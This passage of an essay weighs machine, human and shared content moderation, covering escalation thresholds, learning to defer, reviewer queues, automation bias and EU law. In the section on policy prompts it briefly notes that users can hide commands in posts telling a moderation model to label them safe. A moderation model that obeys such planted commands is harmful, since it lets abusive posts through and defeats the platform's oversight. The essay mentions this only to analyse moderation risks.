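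They also built a hybrid system that combines Delphi with fixed moral rules. Given "mass genocide for greater good", it separates the genocide from the greater good and collects Delphi's judgement of each part. It adds judgements based on ten rules, including "do not kill", and marks which judgements contradict each other. A solver then looks for the most consistent set and gives a final verdict, which in this case is negative. The hybrid did 3.7% better than Delphi on morally charged trick questions and 2.0% worse on ordinary ones.

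This partly answers the critics. A user who disagrees with the hybrid's verdict can trace it to a rule or prediction, and the researchers can explain why they chose that rule. But the user still has no say in choosing the rules, and the people whose judgements trained Delphi still don't know how it uses them.

### Policy prompts and the loss of discussion

Moderation has since moved towards policy prompts, which avoid some of Delphi's problems because the platform states the rule openly. In *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026) argue that rules alone are still not enough. They draw on earlier research to describe how policy prompts work and what might happen to communities that adopt them, but they did not test their conclusion with an experiment.

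Some of those reasons are technical. The company that developed a model gives it instructions that take priority over a platform's policy, so the model may still treat quoted threats as forbidden after the platform has told it to allow them. Users can also hide commands in their posts, such as a line telling the model to label the post as safe. Neumann and colleagues therefore want platforms to test how changes in a prompt affect the verdicts instead of assuming that the model will follow it. Better models and more testing could reduce these problems.

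Their other reasons concern the work moderators do besides applying rules. Moderators discuss borderline cases, hear appeals and notice when a word has changed its meaning. In a forum run by volunteers, this is also how members learn what their community expects. Neumann and colleagues fear that if a model takes over, volunteers will lose that expertise and start writing rules that the model can process rather than rules that suit the forum. Moderators may also keep the prompt secret so that users can't get around it, which makes decisions harder for members to challenge. The town forum would have to weigh evasion against members' ability to challenge decisions when deciding whether to publish its clause about inviting others to join in.

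They quote the writer Maggie Nelson: "Words change depending on who speaks them; there is no cure". They argue that a model relies on a distorted reflection of how people used language in the past, so "AI can only look backward". Because a model also can't take responsibility for its decisions, they think it should only assist people or add to their discussions.

The claim about looking backward is too strong. Suppose pupils at a school start calling a disabled classmate "the lamp". The insult won't be in the training data of a model trained last year. But once a teacher reports it, the platform can add a line to the prompt and the model can apply it the same day. The model might even infer the meaning from the replies in a thread. A reviewer in another country wouldn't know the insult either until someone told her. The example does support the narrower point that someone who knew the pupils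 had to notice the change and report it. Platforms need people like that teacher and a way to hear from them, but she doesn't have to review every later post that uses the insult.

### Scale as a reason to automate

Companies usually answer arguments like these with numbers, such as the four million posts a month for each Facebook reviewer. Gillespie (2020), in *Content moderation, AI, and the question of scale*, questions whether such numbers justify as much as people think. Platforms need human judgements but don't want humans to have to make them, and they are so large that AI seems inevitable. He argues that even if platforms could automate moderation effectively, it is not clear that they should.

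The company decides how many reviewers to hire and chooses to apply one set of rules to people who have little in common. An essay on scale in the magazine Logic argues that very large platforms differ in kind from small ones, even though companies still speak of their "community" in the singular. Members of a town forum may know Dan and the bakery, but nobody at a platform with billions of users knows more than a tiny fraction of the people involved.

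Scale still matters. The same essay points out that forbidden material can stay online for hours, days or years, and that even images of child abuse are sometimes briefly available. Splitting a giant platform into thousands of forums would bring in more people who know their communities, but it would not reduce the number of such images. When software can reliably recognise this material, waiting for a human decision would prolong the harm to the child. Gillespie's argument is more persuasive for cases like the curtains, where speed helps little if the system misinterprets the comment.

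### Whether machines can't judge or shouldn't

Much of the evidence for human judgement consists of machine errors, and that evidence can go out of date as models improve. If the only objection to Delphi were that crowdworkers rejected 7% of its answers, a better model would eventually remove it. Researchers can also test the abilities to recognise feelings and predict hurt, and nothing in the argument so far shows that software could never have them.

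Some of the objections would remain even if a model always reached the verdict that a careful and well-informed panel would reach. The woman whose screenshot the platform removed could still reasonably want someone with the power to change the decision to listen to her reasons. The forum's volunteers would still lose practice in discussing their own rules. These are arguments that certain judgements should belong to people whatever machines can do.

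These arguments support less human involvement than their defenders sometimes suggest. Hardly anyone wants a hearing about an advertisement for fake watches. A company can also take responsibility for its software, as a manufacturer does for a faulty brake, without having an employee check each post. The arguments are strongest for having people write the rules, decide on exceptions and hear appeals. They are also strong where a mistake could ruin a life, as when a platform reports someone to the police, because an appeal may come too late to help.

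Reserving grave cases for people is difficult in practice, however, because someone or something has to find those cases first. Software that classifies "Love the new curtains" as only a compliment will not send the comment to a reviewer, no matter how good the reviewer's judgement is.

Supporters of automation also reply that the thoughtful human judge in these examples barely exists. A moderator with 10 to 30 seconds per post has little time for empathy. She may recognise anger or fear at a glance, but she can't work out a stranger's relationships, and after thousands of posts she may have stopped caring to cope with the work. A model that reads the whole thread could be a more attentive judge than she is.

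This is a good objection to the way some companies use reviewers. It doesn't show that people would judge badly if they had more time, and judging by Meta's own figures, some reviewers could spend several minutes on a post. But giving reviewers that time makes human judgement more expensive than one might expect from a promise to keep people involved. In 30 seconds a reviewer can read the caption on the woman's screenshot. To connect it with a remark about curtains several months later, the reviewer would need the history of both accounts and time to read it.

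## The view that people and machines should share the decision

Supporters of shared decisions hope to find that time by sending reviewers fewer cases. Suppose that software already handles most posts and that 130 a day reach each reviewer. If the software could safely settle nine in ten of those too, each reviewer would have 13 left. In an eight-hour shift, that would allow more than half an hour per case, which is enough to read the history of two accounts. The platform would have to keep its reviewers even though their workload had fallen.

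Supporters also argue that people and machines make different mistakes. In *AI, Meet Human*, a survey of systems that combine the two, Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues (2024) write that machines often fail at tasks that need common sense or context, but can work at a scale that people can't. A platform could then do better than with either alone by sending each post to whichever was more likely to judge it correctly. This wouldn't help with posts that both misjudge, which might include the comment about the curtains.

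In the simplest arrangement that Punzi and colleagues describe, the machine judges every case and a person accepts or rejects its verdict. In another, extra software assigns each case to either the machine or a person. In the most ambitious one, the machine and the person correct each other over several rounds before settling on an answer. Most proposals for large platforms use software to assign cases, since people could not check a verdict on every post.

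The difficult part is choosing which cases go to a person. A platform can base this on the machine's confidence, the harm a mistake would do, how much reviewers would disagree, or rules that people write in advance. It can also divide the work on a single case, so that software gathers the background and a person decides.

### When a review is worth its cost

The common rule with two thresholds goes by confidence, but it leaves open where the thresholds should be. A little algebra gives an answer. Suppose a model estimates a probability p that a post is harmful. Keeping a harmful post costs K, removing a harmless one costs R, and a review costs H. Assume for now that reviewers are always right. The expected costs are:

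- keep the post: pK
- remove the post: (1 − p)R
- send it to a reviewer: H

The platform should choose the smallest. Review is the cheapest option when H is less than both pK and (1 − p)R, which means when

H/K < p < 1 − H/R

If K = 40, R = 10 and H = 2, in any unit, the lower limit is 2/40 = 0.05 and the upper limit is 1 − 2/10 = 0.80, so posts with p between them go to a person. The range extends much closer to 0 than to 1 because missing a harmful post is four times as bad as removing a harmless one. Without reviewers, the platform would switch from keeping to removing posts at p = 0.20, where either choice has an expected loss of 8. A reviewer is most useful at that point, reducing the expected loss from 8 to 2.

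Now suppose that mistakes matter less, with K = R = 2.5. Review would require p to be both above 0.8 and below 0.2, which is impossible. Even at p = 0.5, where the machine is only guessing, the expected loss from its guess is 1.25, so the platform shouldn't spend 2 on review. In general, review can be worthwhile at some value of p only if H is less than KR/(K + R).

The same formula therefore accounts for both confidence and stakes. An obscure joke with p = 0.5 stays with the machine if mistakes about it cost 2.5. A plain death threat with p = 0.9 goes to a person if K = 400 and R = 100, even though the machine's confidence is fairly high.

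Reviewers do make mistakes, however. If a reviewer is wrong with probability e, whatever the post, the cost of a review becomes

H + e[pK + (1 − p)R]

With e = 0.1 and the first set of costs, this comes to 3 + 3p, which is less than 40p when p is above 3/37 (about 0.08) and less than 10(1 − p) when p is below 7/13 (about 0.54). Posts with p between 0.54 and 0.80 used to go to review, but removing them at once now has a lower expected cost, because the reviewer would leave up some of the harmful ones at a cost of 40 each.

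| Situation | K | R | H | Reviewer's error rate | Values of p sent to review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First example | 40 | 10 | 2 | 0 | 0.05 to 0.80 |
| Minor mistakes | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2 | 0 | none |
| Fallible reviewer | 40 | 10 | 2 | 10% | 0.08 to 0.54 |
| Ten times the stakes | 400 | 100 | 2 | 0 | 0.005 to 0.98 |
| Ten times the stakes, fallible reviewer | 400 | 100 | 2 | 10% | 0.03 to 0.68 |
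| Costlier review | 40 | 10 | 5 | 0 | 0.125 to 0.50 |

When the stakes are higher, the cost of a review becomes almost irrelevant, but the reviewer's mistakes still matter. As long as K is four times R, a reviewer who errs 10% of the time is not worth consulting when the machine's score is above about 0.69, however grave the case. In the first example, a reviewer who errs more than 37.5% of the time is not worth consulting at all. So a platform that wants people to decide its gravest cases has to make them more accurate by giving them more time, training and background. These figures assume that the reviewer ignores the machine's score. She might do better by weighing it against what she sees, or worse if she accepts it without checking enough, a tendency known as automation bias.

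The rule also requires p to be accurate. If a fifth of the posts that the model scores at 0.02 are actually harmful, the platform in the first example leaves them all up, and its average loss per post is 8 instead of the expected 0.8.

The right K can be even harder to find. Suppose the model gives the comment about the curtains a p of 0.01. With K = 40, the platform keeps the comment without review. With K = 400, the lower limit falls to 0.005 and a person reviews it. But the words of the comment don't show that the stakes are high, so to choose the higher K, the platform would have to know that the woman had reported a threat from the same man.

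### Whose costs to count

Somebody has to choose K and R, and the values depend on whom the platform asks. In *How do you feel?*, Lammerts, Lippmann and colleagues (2023) showed 160 social media users tweets together with the decisions of an invented platform, SocialNet, and measured how strongly the users agreed or disagreed with each decision. The researchers preferred a measure that let participants answer with any number, so someone who found one mistake twice as bad as another could give it a number twice as large. A five-point scale would have shown which mistakes people found worse, but not how many times worse.

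The ratio is what their threshold needs. If a wrong decision is γ times as bad as a right one is good, the platform should accept the machine's decision only when its confidence is at least

γ / (γ + 1)

That is 0.5 when γ = 1 and 0.9 when γ = 9. The formula leaves out the cost of the review and the reviewer's mistakes.

Participants minded more when SocialNet acted against a harmless tweet than when it missed a hateful one, so they would set R above K, the reverse of the example with 40 and 10. The survey is not a good reason to reverse the numbers for death threats, because it used only 40 tweets, half of them hateful, and recruited people as regular users of social media, not as targets of abuse. But it does show that a platform can't assume its users prefer caution.

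Lammerts and colleagues then applied users' values to three hate speech models. The best confidence thresholds were much higher for tweets from sources outside the models' training data than for tweets from familiar sources, so more decisions should have gone to people. These models are older than today's LLMs, but the problem remains, because confidence scores that a developer checked on last year's posts may be unreliable after a new insult or kind of joke spreads.

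### Learning whom to ask

A confidence rule doesn't account for what reviewers are good at. Suppose a platform's reviewers recognise sarcasm easily but don't know the slang that teenage gamers use. Whenever the model is unsure about that slang, the rule sends the post to people who are even more likely to misjudge it than the model is.

Learning to defer addresses this by training a classifier together with a second component that chooses whether the classifier or a person decides. Lykouris and Weng trace the underlying idea, that a system can accept a fixed penalty to avoid a decision, to papers by C. K. Chow from 1957 and 1970. In the newer versions they describe, training reduces the sum of the machine's mistakes on the posts it keeps, people's mistakes on the posts it passes to them, and the cost of asking them. The system in the example would learn to pass the sarcasm to people and keep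 the slang. Training could also focus its classifier on the posts it keeps.

A developer needs posts for this that reviewers have already judged and whose correct answers are known. The method assumes that reviewers will keep performing as they did in those records. If the sarcasm experts leave and the platform hires people who know the slang, the system will send cases to the wrong judge until it is trained on new records.

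### Queues and missing labels

These methods assume that a reviewer is always available at a fixed cost. On a large platform, reviewers have a queue of cases, and each case added to it delays others. Lykouris and Weng wrote that, to their knowledge, earlier work on learning to defer had not considered limited reviewer capacity, and they built a model that does.

In their model, the software has access only to a post's type, meaning the features a program can extract from it, and not to how harmful the post is. When a post arrives, the software immediately keeps or removes it and may also queue it for review. The first decision stands until a reviewer confirms or reverses it. A mistake does damage in every period until then, or until the post is so old that nobody looks at it.

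Two invented types of post show how this differs from a rule about borderline posts. Posts of the first type are mildly rude. Half do harm worth 0.1 an hour and half do good worth 0.1 an hour, so they are exactly borderline. Whether the software keeps or removes them all, it loses an average of only 0.05 an hour per post. The second type consists of 95% friendly jokes, which do good worth 1 an hour, and 5% real threats, which do harm worth 10 an hour. These posts do more good than harm on average, so the software keeps them, but the threats cause an average loss of 0.5 an hour per post. Thresholds based on average harm would send the rude posts to reviewers and might leave the threats unreviewed.

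Lykouris and Weng instead send a post to review when

β × r × ℓ ≥ Q

Here r is the expected loss per period if nobody reviews the post, ℓ is the post's lifetime, Q is the number of posts of the same type already waiting, and β is a scaling factor. With β = 0.05 and a lifetime of 400 hours, a post of the second type joins the queue if no more than 10 others of its type are waiting. A mildly rude post joins only if at most one other mildly rude post is waiting. This is like letting H in the earlier formula rise when reviewers are busy and fall when they are free. When reviewers finish a case, they take the next one from the type with the longest queue, adjusted for how quickly people can review that type.

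Lykouris and Weng compare policies by regret, the average loss beyond that of an idealised system with the same reviewing capacity but no delays. In their example, one post arrives each period and a reviewer takes two periods on average to review it. Using only the machine leaves the reviewer idle, while sending her every post lets the queue grow until most posts reach the end of their lifetime unread. Under either policy, regret grows at least in proportion to the lifetime of posts, so quadrupling the lifetime quadruples the lower bound. Under the new rule, regret grows at most roughly with the square root of the lifetime, so the same change only doubles the upper bound. Lykouris and Weng also prove that no fixed, deterministic policy can avoid growth of that order in every setting.

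In the worst case, any pair of fixed thresholds does as badly as the machine alone, because every post that arrives falls outside them. In a simulation where the number of reviewers repeatedly dropped from nine to two and recovered, the new rule's regret stayed close to zero. Five simpler policies did much worse, including one that adjusted to the number of reviewers but not to the queue.

Reviewers also produce the labels from which the software learns, and the obvious way to choose posts for review can leave some types unlabelled. Suppose the software leans towards sending unfamiliar types of post to review, but always serves the longest queue first. In another of their examples, text posts are harmful half the time and videos 95% of the time. Videos lose relevance much sooner, so the software lets fewer of them into the queue, and the text queue is always longer. Reviewers therefore almost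 certainly never see a video. With no labels, the software estimates the harm of videos as zero and keeps them all on the platform.

The remedy is a separate place in the queue for posts whose labels would teach the software most. Reviewers see the post in this place first, and it holds only one at a time so that learning doesn't take up too much of their time. In a simulation of 100,000 periods, the software with this reserved place soon learned that posts of the second type were harmful, while the software without it received no labels for them. A platform could use the same method to send reviewers a few posts that its classifier confidently allows.

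These simulations all use invented data. Lykouris and Weng also assume that a reviewer sees the true harm of every post, and they leave fallible reviewers as an open question. Their model spreads a post's harm evenly over its life, but a threat to come to someone's house tonight may do all its harm before morning. A platform would need to add deadlines to the rule for such posts.

### Predicting an LLM's mistakes

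Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), most of whom work for the Los Angeles company Zefr, cite research in *LLM Performance Predictors* showing that when LLMs are asked how confident they are, their answers are poorly calibrated and change with the wording of the prompt. They instead train a second, much simpler model to predict whether the LLM's verdict is right.

The LLM must answer with a single digit: 0 if the post doesn't belong to a forbidden category, 1 if it does, 2 if the evidence is inconclusive and 3 if the category's definition is inconclusive. The second model receives the probabilities that the LLM assigned to the possible digits, the confidence that the LLM states in words and numbers, and any answer of 2 or 3. The probabilities help because an LLM that gives 52% to "yes" and 45% to "no" is more likely to be wrong than one that gives 98% to "yes". The second model learns from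 labelled examples how to weigh these signals to estimate the chance that the LLM is right, and the platform escalates the post if that chance falls below a threshold.

Asking the LLM to reason step by step made matters worse because it raised the model's confidence without making that confidence more accurate. The researchers left these confidence signals out of their results.

Besides triggering a review, the digits 2 and 3 can determine who handles the case. If the model receives the threatened woman's screenshot without her caption, it lacks evidence, and someone should find the caption. If it has the caption but the rule doesn't mention victims who quote threats, the policy is unclear. Bachar and colleagues would send missing evidence to senior reviewers and unclear policy to the people who write the rules. This seems to be their most useful idea. When it was unclear whether a round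 of applause on the town forum was an invitation to join in, a reviewer could have settled that one post, but a better definition settled all the later ones too.

However, the LLMs gave these answers in fewer than 5% of cases, and they can flag missing evidence only if something in the post suggests that it is missing, which nothing in "Love the new curtains" does. A senior reviewer who receives the same incomplete post has much the same problem unless she can look for more evidence.

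The researchers tested the method on 1,680 English texts from an OpenAI dataset covering hate, self-harm, sexual content and violence, and on 1,500 short videos in 12 languages. The videos fell into three categories: death, injury and war; drugs, alcohol and tobacco; and content for children. The researchers used nine LLMs, including GPT-4o and small versions of Gemini 2.0 and 2.5, which are no longer recent. Because the LLMs were usually right, the researchers removed many of the correct verdicts so that the data for the second model would include enough mistakes. The share of posts escalated in the tests is therefore weak evidence of the share that would be escalated on a real platform.

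On the texts, the method cost less than escalating by any single signal for all seven LLMs tested. For GPT-4o mini, the reported cost fell from $132 with the best single signal to $38, and the number of escalations fell from 331 to 148. Trusting the LLM every time cost $127. Results on the videos were less consistent, with GPT-4o mini's cost falling from $37 to $22, but the method costing $45 and $47 for two other LLMs, more than the $42 for never escalating.

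The savings look larger than they are because of how Bachar and colleagues calculate cost. They count a review as about 0.64 of a mistake. Their formula adds 1 to the total when a mistake gets through and subtracts 1 when a reviewer catches it. Catching a mistake instead of missing it therefore lowers the total by 1.36, even after the review is counted. The usual method, which counts a caught mistake as zero, would lower it by 0.36.

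A rough recalculation from the scores reported for GPT-4o mini on the texts suggests that about 105 of the 148 escalated verdicts were wrong and that 45 wrong verdicts got through. Under standard accounting, which counts every escalation as 0.64 of a mistake, the total is 45 + 0.64 × 148, or the equivalent of about 140 mistakes. The total is 150 for trusting the LLM every time and about 245 for the best single signal. The method still easily beats the single signals, but its saving over having no reviewers shrinks from 70% to about 7%.

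The price assigned to a mistake matters even more. Bachar and colleagues estimated it from the business a company loses when customers notice errors and leave, and in one prompt they told the LLM that it is a "meticulous Chief Marketing Officer". If the system misses a threat and a man injures his former partner, who was never a customer, her injury does not add to the estimated cost.

Their price means K = R = 1 and H = 0.64 in the escalation formula. Review would be worthwhile only if H were below 0.5, so a platform with a well-calibrated p would never send a post to a person. Some escalations in the test were worthwhile only because certain verdicts were more likely to be wrong than right. If a mistake instead cost 100 times as much as a review, a person would see every post with a p between 0.01 and 0.99. The researchers acknowledge that real costs vary with the severity of the case.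 They also count every escalated mistake as caught, so their reviewer never errs, like the one in the queueing model.

### Sending divisive cases to a panel

All the methods so far assume that each post has a right decision, which a good reviewer would reach. *Venire* (Koshy, Choi and colleagues, 2024) starts from the observation that moderators often disagree. In two earlier studies of large Reddit forums, moderators who reviewed old comments again disagreed with the original decision more than a quarter of the time. Whether a user's comment is removed may therefore depend on which moderator happens to review it. Having several people judge every comment would reduce the role of chance, but volunteer moderators don't have the time.

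Venire is a tool that recommends a panel only when moderators are likely to disagree. Its model learns from a forum's records how each moderator tends to decide, and predicts how all of them would vote on a new comment. Venire suggests a panel if the predicted majority is below 70%, or if a moderator has just entered a decision that the model predicts at least 80% of the others would oppose. Panel members can't see how others have voted until they vote themselves, and the majority decides.

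The researchers simulated such panels with 107,620 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan, each of which five people had rated for toxicity. The final decision matched the majority of the five almost as often when just over 30% of comments went to a panel as when all of them did.

They repeated the test under more realistic conditions, with crowdworkers who applied a rule against rudeness from the forum r/ChangeMyView. The model had only 3,280 training examples, each judged by one person, as in most moderation records. They had to send about 60% of comments to a panel to get nearly the same benefit. The model was 62% accurate at predicting whether raters would be divided, about as accurate as the raters themselves.

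How the system chose cases made a large difference. The best method sent a comment to a panel when the first person's decision differed from the majority decision the model predicted. Choosing the comments on which it expected the most disagreement didn't improve consistency. A small calculation shows why. If five people split three to two, one person chosen at random gives the majority's answer 60% of the time, and a panel of three gives it 70% of the time. If they split four to one, the figures are 80% and 100%. Panels therefore help more when one person holds an unusual view than when opinion is closely divided. A moderation team may still want to see the closely divided cases, because they show where its rule needs work.

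Six moderators also tried Venire on a copy of r/ChangeMyView's queue, pretending to be new to the team. They started panels when they felt unsure, and five of them considered starting one when the model's prediction differed from their own view. On the whole, they said the predictions did not change their opinion of a comment, though people may not notice when a machine influences them. Some of the eight moderators interviewed earlier worried about the extra work and the delay. One said that an answer after three days is useless because nobody is reading the post any more. Another suggested using panels for appeals, so that they wouldn't delay the first decision.

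Koshy and colleagues did not test the tool in a live forum. Their results are encouraging for rules about rudeness, where a forum can reasonably let a majority of its moderators decide. They are less relevant to serious cases, where the right decision often depends on establishing a fact. Three moderators who see only a photograph of a dog and a remark about curtains will all approve the remark, and the model will correctly predict that they agree. Venire's design assumes that individual reviewers can be wrong but that their majority is right by definition, and in this case the majority would be wrong.

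### Rules in advance and background for reviewers

A platform can also let people decide beforehand where the model may act alone. The town forum could let the model remove posts that link to known scam sites, or insults that contain one of a dozen words, and send everything else to a volunteer. Researchers call this conditional delegation and have tried it in an experiment on moderation. The volunteers don't have to trust the model's confidence, because they can read the rule, test it on old posts and withdraw it if it goes wrong. They also make the value judgement openly, for example by deciding that no model may close the account of someone who has reported a threat.

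Writing such rules is harder than reviewing posts under them. The writers have to predict where the model will be reliable, and a word list that was safe to use in spring may by autumn include a word that has become a harmless nickname. The rules can also send reviewers too many posts. If a person had to decide every post that mentions suicide, the queue on a large platform would fill with song lyrics and film reviews. The same rule would miss a teenager's post about giving away his guitar, which can be a warning sign even though it never mentions suicide.

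Dividing the work by task, unlike these ways of assigning cases, gives the reviewer more information than the machine had. When the former partner comments on the curtains, software could search for earlier reports between the two accounts, find the woman's screenshot and her later mention of moving, and show all this beside the comment. The reviewer would then decide what the comment means and whether to warn her. Software is better at this search because it can go through two long histories in seconds, while the reviewer is better at understanding what it means that the former partner has seen her windows.

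The reviewer can do much more in her half-hour if the software does the searching. But she has to read what it found, not just its summary, and she depends on its choice of what to include. If the software attributes the threat in the screenshot to the woman because it was posted from her account, the reviewer may start with the wrong idea of who is in danger. The platform also has to trigger the search. It could run one whenever someone comments on the account of a person who has reported him, whatever the comment's score. That rule would catch the remark about the curtains even if no software understood it, but only if the woman had reported the man who made it and he was still using the same account.

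## The view that adding a human reviewer is not enough

Suppose the rule works and a reviewer receives the comment about the curtains, along with the earlier threat, the woman's mention of her move and the software's suggestion, "Compliment, keep". Critics of shared decisions doubt that she will overrule the suggestion. They think it unfair to blame her if she doesn't, since she chose neither the software nor the time she has for each case. They also argue that other people made the most important decisions before the comment reached her, and that she might not speak for the woman whose safety depends on the decision. They object to treating a person's presence as proof that a system is safe, but they need not want the machine to decide alone.

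### Following the machine

Automation bias can lead a reviewer to overlook a threat because the software raised no alert. It can also lead her to follow a wrong suggestion even when the evidence against it is in front of her, as she would if she approved the comment about the curtains.

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies that call for people to oversee algorithms. Some restrict decisions made "solely" by machines, others rely on officials' discretion, and the most demanding specify "meaningful" oversight. He found little evidence that any of these approaches protects people. Police in London, for example, judged three times as many matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct as actually were. In other studies he reviews, automation bias persisted after training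 and explicit instructions to check the software, and explanations sometimes made people trust wrong suggestions more.

Overruling the algorithm more often does not necessarily lead to better decisions. Judges in several parts of the United States frequently departed from risk assessments, typically to detain defendants whom the algorithm had recommended for release. They also often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Yet Green notes that some official guidance treats a decision as fully automated if people agree with the algorithm too often. That guidance would give reviewers a reason to disagree occasionally even with a very accurate system.

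Careful checking is hard to sustain when the machine is usually right, because it can add more mistakes than it removes. Suppose a moderator gets 130 posts a day with suggestions that are right 99% of the time. If she accepts them all unread, she makes about 1.3 mistakes a day. If she reads every post and catches every wrong suggestion, but wrongly overrules 2% of the right ones, she makes about 2.6. A manager who counts mistakes would prefer that she accept every suggestion unread. Checking is better only if the mistakes she catches are much worse than the ones she adds, which a simple accuracy score doesn't measure.

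Most of Green's evidence comes from government, where an official often sees a score for one person and then makes the final decision. His review also includes a counterexample: staff who used an algorithm to screen reports of child neglect and abuse overrode many of its errors. The objection applies most directly when a person accepts or rejects a machine's verdict. A platform that escalates only the posts its model cannot classify with confidence can send them without a verdict, so the reviewer is less likely to defer to the model.

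### Taking the blame

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares human operators to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the person nearest to an automated system takes the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the system's reputation.

One of her examples is the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained out of the reactor. The operators thought too much water was flowing, so they shut off pumps that the automatic safety system had started. The control room had no direct indicator of the reactor's water level, so they had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full throughout the accident. The plant's managers had also ignored repeated trouble with clogged filters. Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times ran a front-page headline blaming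 the accident primarily on human error. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but she objects that public accounts concentrated on them and gave too little attention to the people who designed the control room and ran the plant.

A moderator who sees only a photograph of a dog and a remark about curtains has a similar problem. If she approves the remark and the man later attacks the woman, the platform's records will show that a trained person found nothing wrong with it, but they may not show who decided to leave the account history off her screen. Green argues that requiring human oversight of government algorithms can likewise shift responsibility from the leaders who chose an algorithm to relatively powerless front-line staff.

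In the European Union, however, the law does hold the company responsible. The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms, allows fines of up to 6% of global annual turnover for the largest ones. X has already been fined €120 million, according to Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, though that case concerned matters such as its blue check marks. A fined company can still dismiss the moderator, so Elish's worry about workers still applies.

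### Decisions made before the review

The legal scholar evelyn douek (2022) argues in *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* that people look for accountability in the wrong place. The paper criticises the common picture of moderation as a kind of court, where moderators apply rules post by post and users appeal if they lose. Lawmakers who accept this picture give users more rights in individual cases, while companies make larger decisions upstream, such as how far posts spread, which outside bodies to take advice from and which errors they would rather make.

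In an interview with Hendrix (2022) on *The Sunday Show*, she estimated that Facebook had made about 300,000 removal decisions since the interview began. No company gets all of those right, so it has to choose whether to err toward removing too much or too little. Early in the pandemic, Facebook banned advertisements for masks, and its enforcement also affected volunteers who were making them. Looser enforcement would have spared the volunteers but let through more sellers of counterfeit masks. Facebook has also announced temporary "break-glass" measures for tense periods, in which it slows the spread of posts and enforces its rules more strictly, producing more false positives. A reviewer looking at a single post can't see or reverse such a choice.

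In the opening example, moving the classifier to its stricter setting raised the number of missed violations from 1,000 to 4,000. Even a perfect reviewer would see none of the extra 3,000 unless users reported them. Mulligan and Bamberger, in *Allocating Responsibility in Content Moderation*, also argue against treating moderation as a single function. A human check on one part of the process leaves the other parts unchanged.

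Klonick, whose earlier work Douek criticizes, replies in *Of Systems Thinking and Straw Men* (2023) that scholars have described moderation as a system for two decades. She argues that individual cases are part of that system. She fears that Douek, by presenting a focus on cases and a focus on systems as alternatives, could help undo protections that users' advocates fought for. She is also wary of Douek's proposal for a new government agency to oversee the least visible parts of moderation. A review of Douek's work in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, warns that companies could comply with systemic rules on paper and change little.

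Klonick is right that a single case can expose a fault in the system. Facebook once deleted a user's post but left up a nearly identical one by the broadcaster Al Jazeera. It restored the user's post as soon as the Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its decisions, took up the case. As the Dangerous Speech Project's *Content moderation needs auditing at scale starting with Israel and Palestine* recounts, the Board then recommended an independent examination of Facebook's moderation in Arabic and Hebrew, including its use of automation. But the Board could do this only because somebody had appealed, so errors that nobody notices or contests have to be found another way.

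### Whose interests the reviewer serves

A moderator answers to her employer, and the people her decisions affect had no part in choosing her. Fieldwork in China shows how this can shape her use of algorithms. Chinese platforms employ many moderators. ChinaFile's *‘Survival Comes First’* reported that moderators made up more than 20% of the 100,000 or more people who worked for ByteDance, the owner of the video app Douyin.

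Zhao and Zhang (2026), in *Human–algorithm interactions in platform governance*, observed work at three large Chinese platforms and interviewed staff. The moderators face two demands that often conflict. Government supervisors may punish the platform if moderators leave up a post that threatens political security, but the platform loses traffic and money if they block too much. To satisfy the government's requirements, the platforms train their algorithms to be too strict in the first screening. Moderators then judge the posts more flexibly, and their corrections lead to changes in the models and the written guidelines.

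This arrangement depends on reviewers disagreeing with the machine, so it is a good counterexample to the idea that they merely approve its suggestions. Zhao and Zhang emphasise the benefits, and say the algorithms also nudge moderators with different preferences towards a shared understanding of what the state and the company want. Their earlier article, *Unpacking platform governance through meaningful human agency* (2025), also treats moderators' discretion as central to how the platforms work.

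A critic could take the same findings as a warning. Moderators who started with different views of what to allow come to share the organisation's view, with the software's help. Their decisions become more accurate in the sense that they better fit what the government and the company demand. A user whose complaint about a local official is removed might call the same decision a mistake. The pressures differ in other countries, but moderators there also apply their employer's guidelines. So a reviewer may exercise real judgement and still not represent the people whose posts she reviews.

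### What EU law requires

EU law relies partly on the individual safeguards that Douek doubts. The most relevant duties come from the DSA and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

| Provision | What it requires |
|---|---|
| DSA, Article 15 | Platforms publish reports on their moderation, including indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of automated tools, and how often they reversed decisions after complaints. |
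| DSA, Article 17 | A platform that removes or demotes a post, or suspends an account, gives the user its reasons and explains any use of automation in the decision. |
| DSA, Article 20 | Users can complain free of charge for at least six months. Qualified staff supervise the decisions on complaints, which the platform can't make solely by automated means. |
| DSA, Article 21 | Users can take a dispute to a certified out-of-court body, whose decision does not bind the platform. |
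| GDPR, Article 22 | People have a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, with exceptions for contracts, consent and specific laws. |

Under the DSA, software may remove the woman's screenshot without anyone looking at it. The platform then has to give her its reasons, disclose that it used software, and involve a member of staff if she complains. She can also complain if she reports the comment about the curtains as illegal and the platform leaves it up. But a member of staff who glances at the case and confirms the software's decision might satisfy the wording of Article 20. Whether she gets a real review depends on how regulators enforce it.

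Published error rates also need careful reading, because a company could report either the share of all posts that its software misjudged or the share of the software's flags that were wrong, which is usually much larger.

Article 22 of the GDPR covers fewer decisions, because it applies only to those with legal or similarly significant effects. Closing an account from which someone earns a living might qualify, but removing a holiday photograph hardly would. Green objects that the protection is easy to avoid because it covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a company can add a person who approves whatever the machine proposes. Guidance from data protection authorities says that approval without real review isn't enough, but Green found that none of the policies he surveyed defines meaningful oversight.

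The European Commission has proposed, in its Digital Omnibus package, to change Article 22. EDRi (2026), a digital rights organisation that opposes the change, describes it as a move away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi policy officer Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) warns in *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance* that a company could justify automation simply because its business model depends on it. A platform that had dismissed its reviewers might then argue that automated decisions were necessary.

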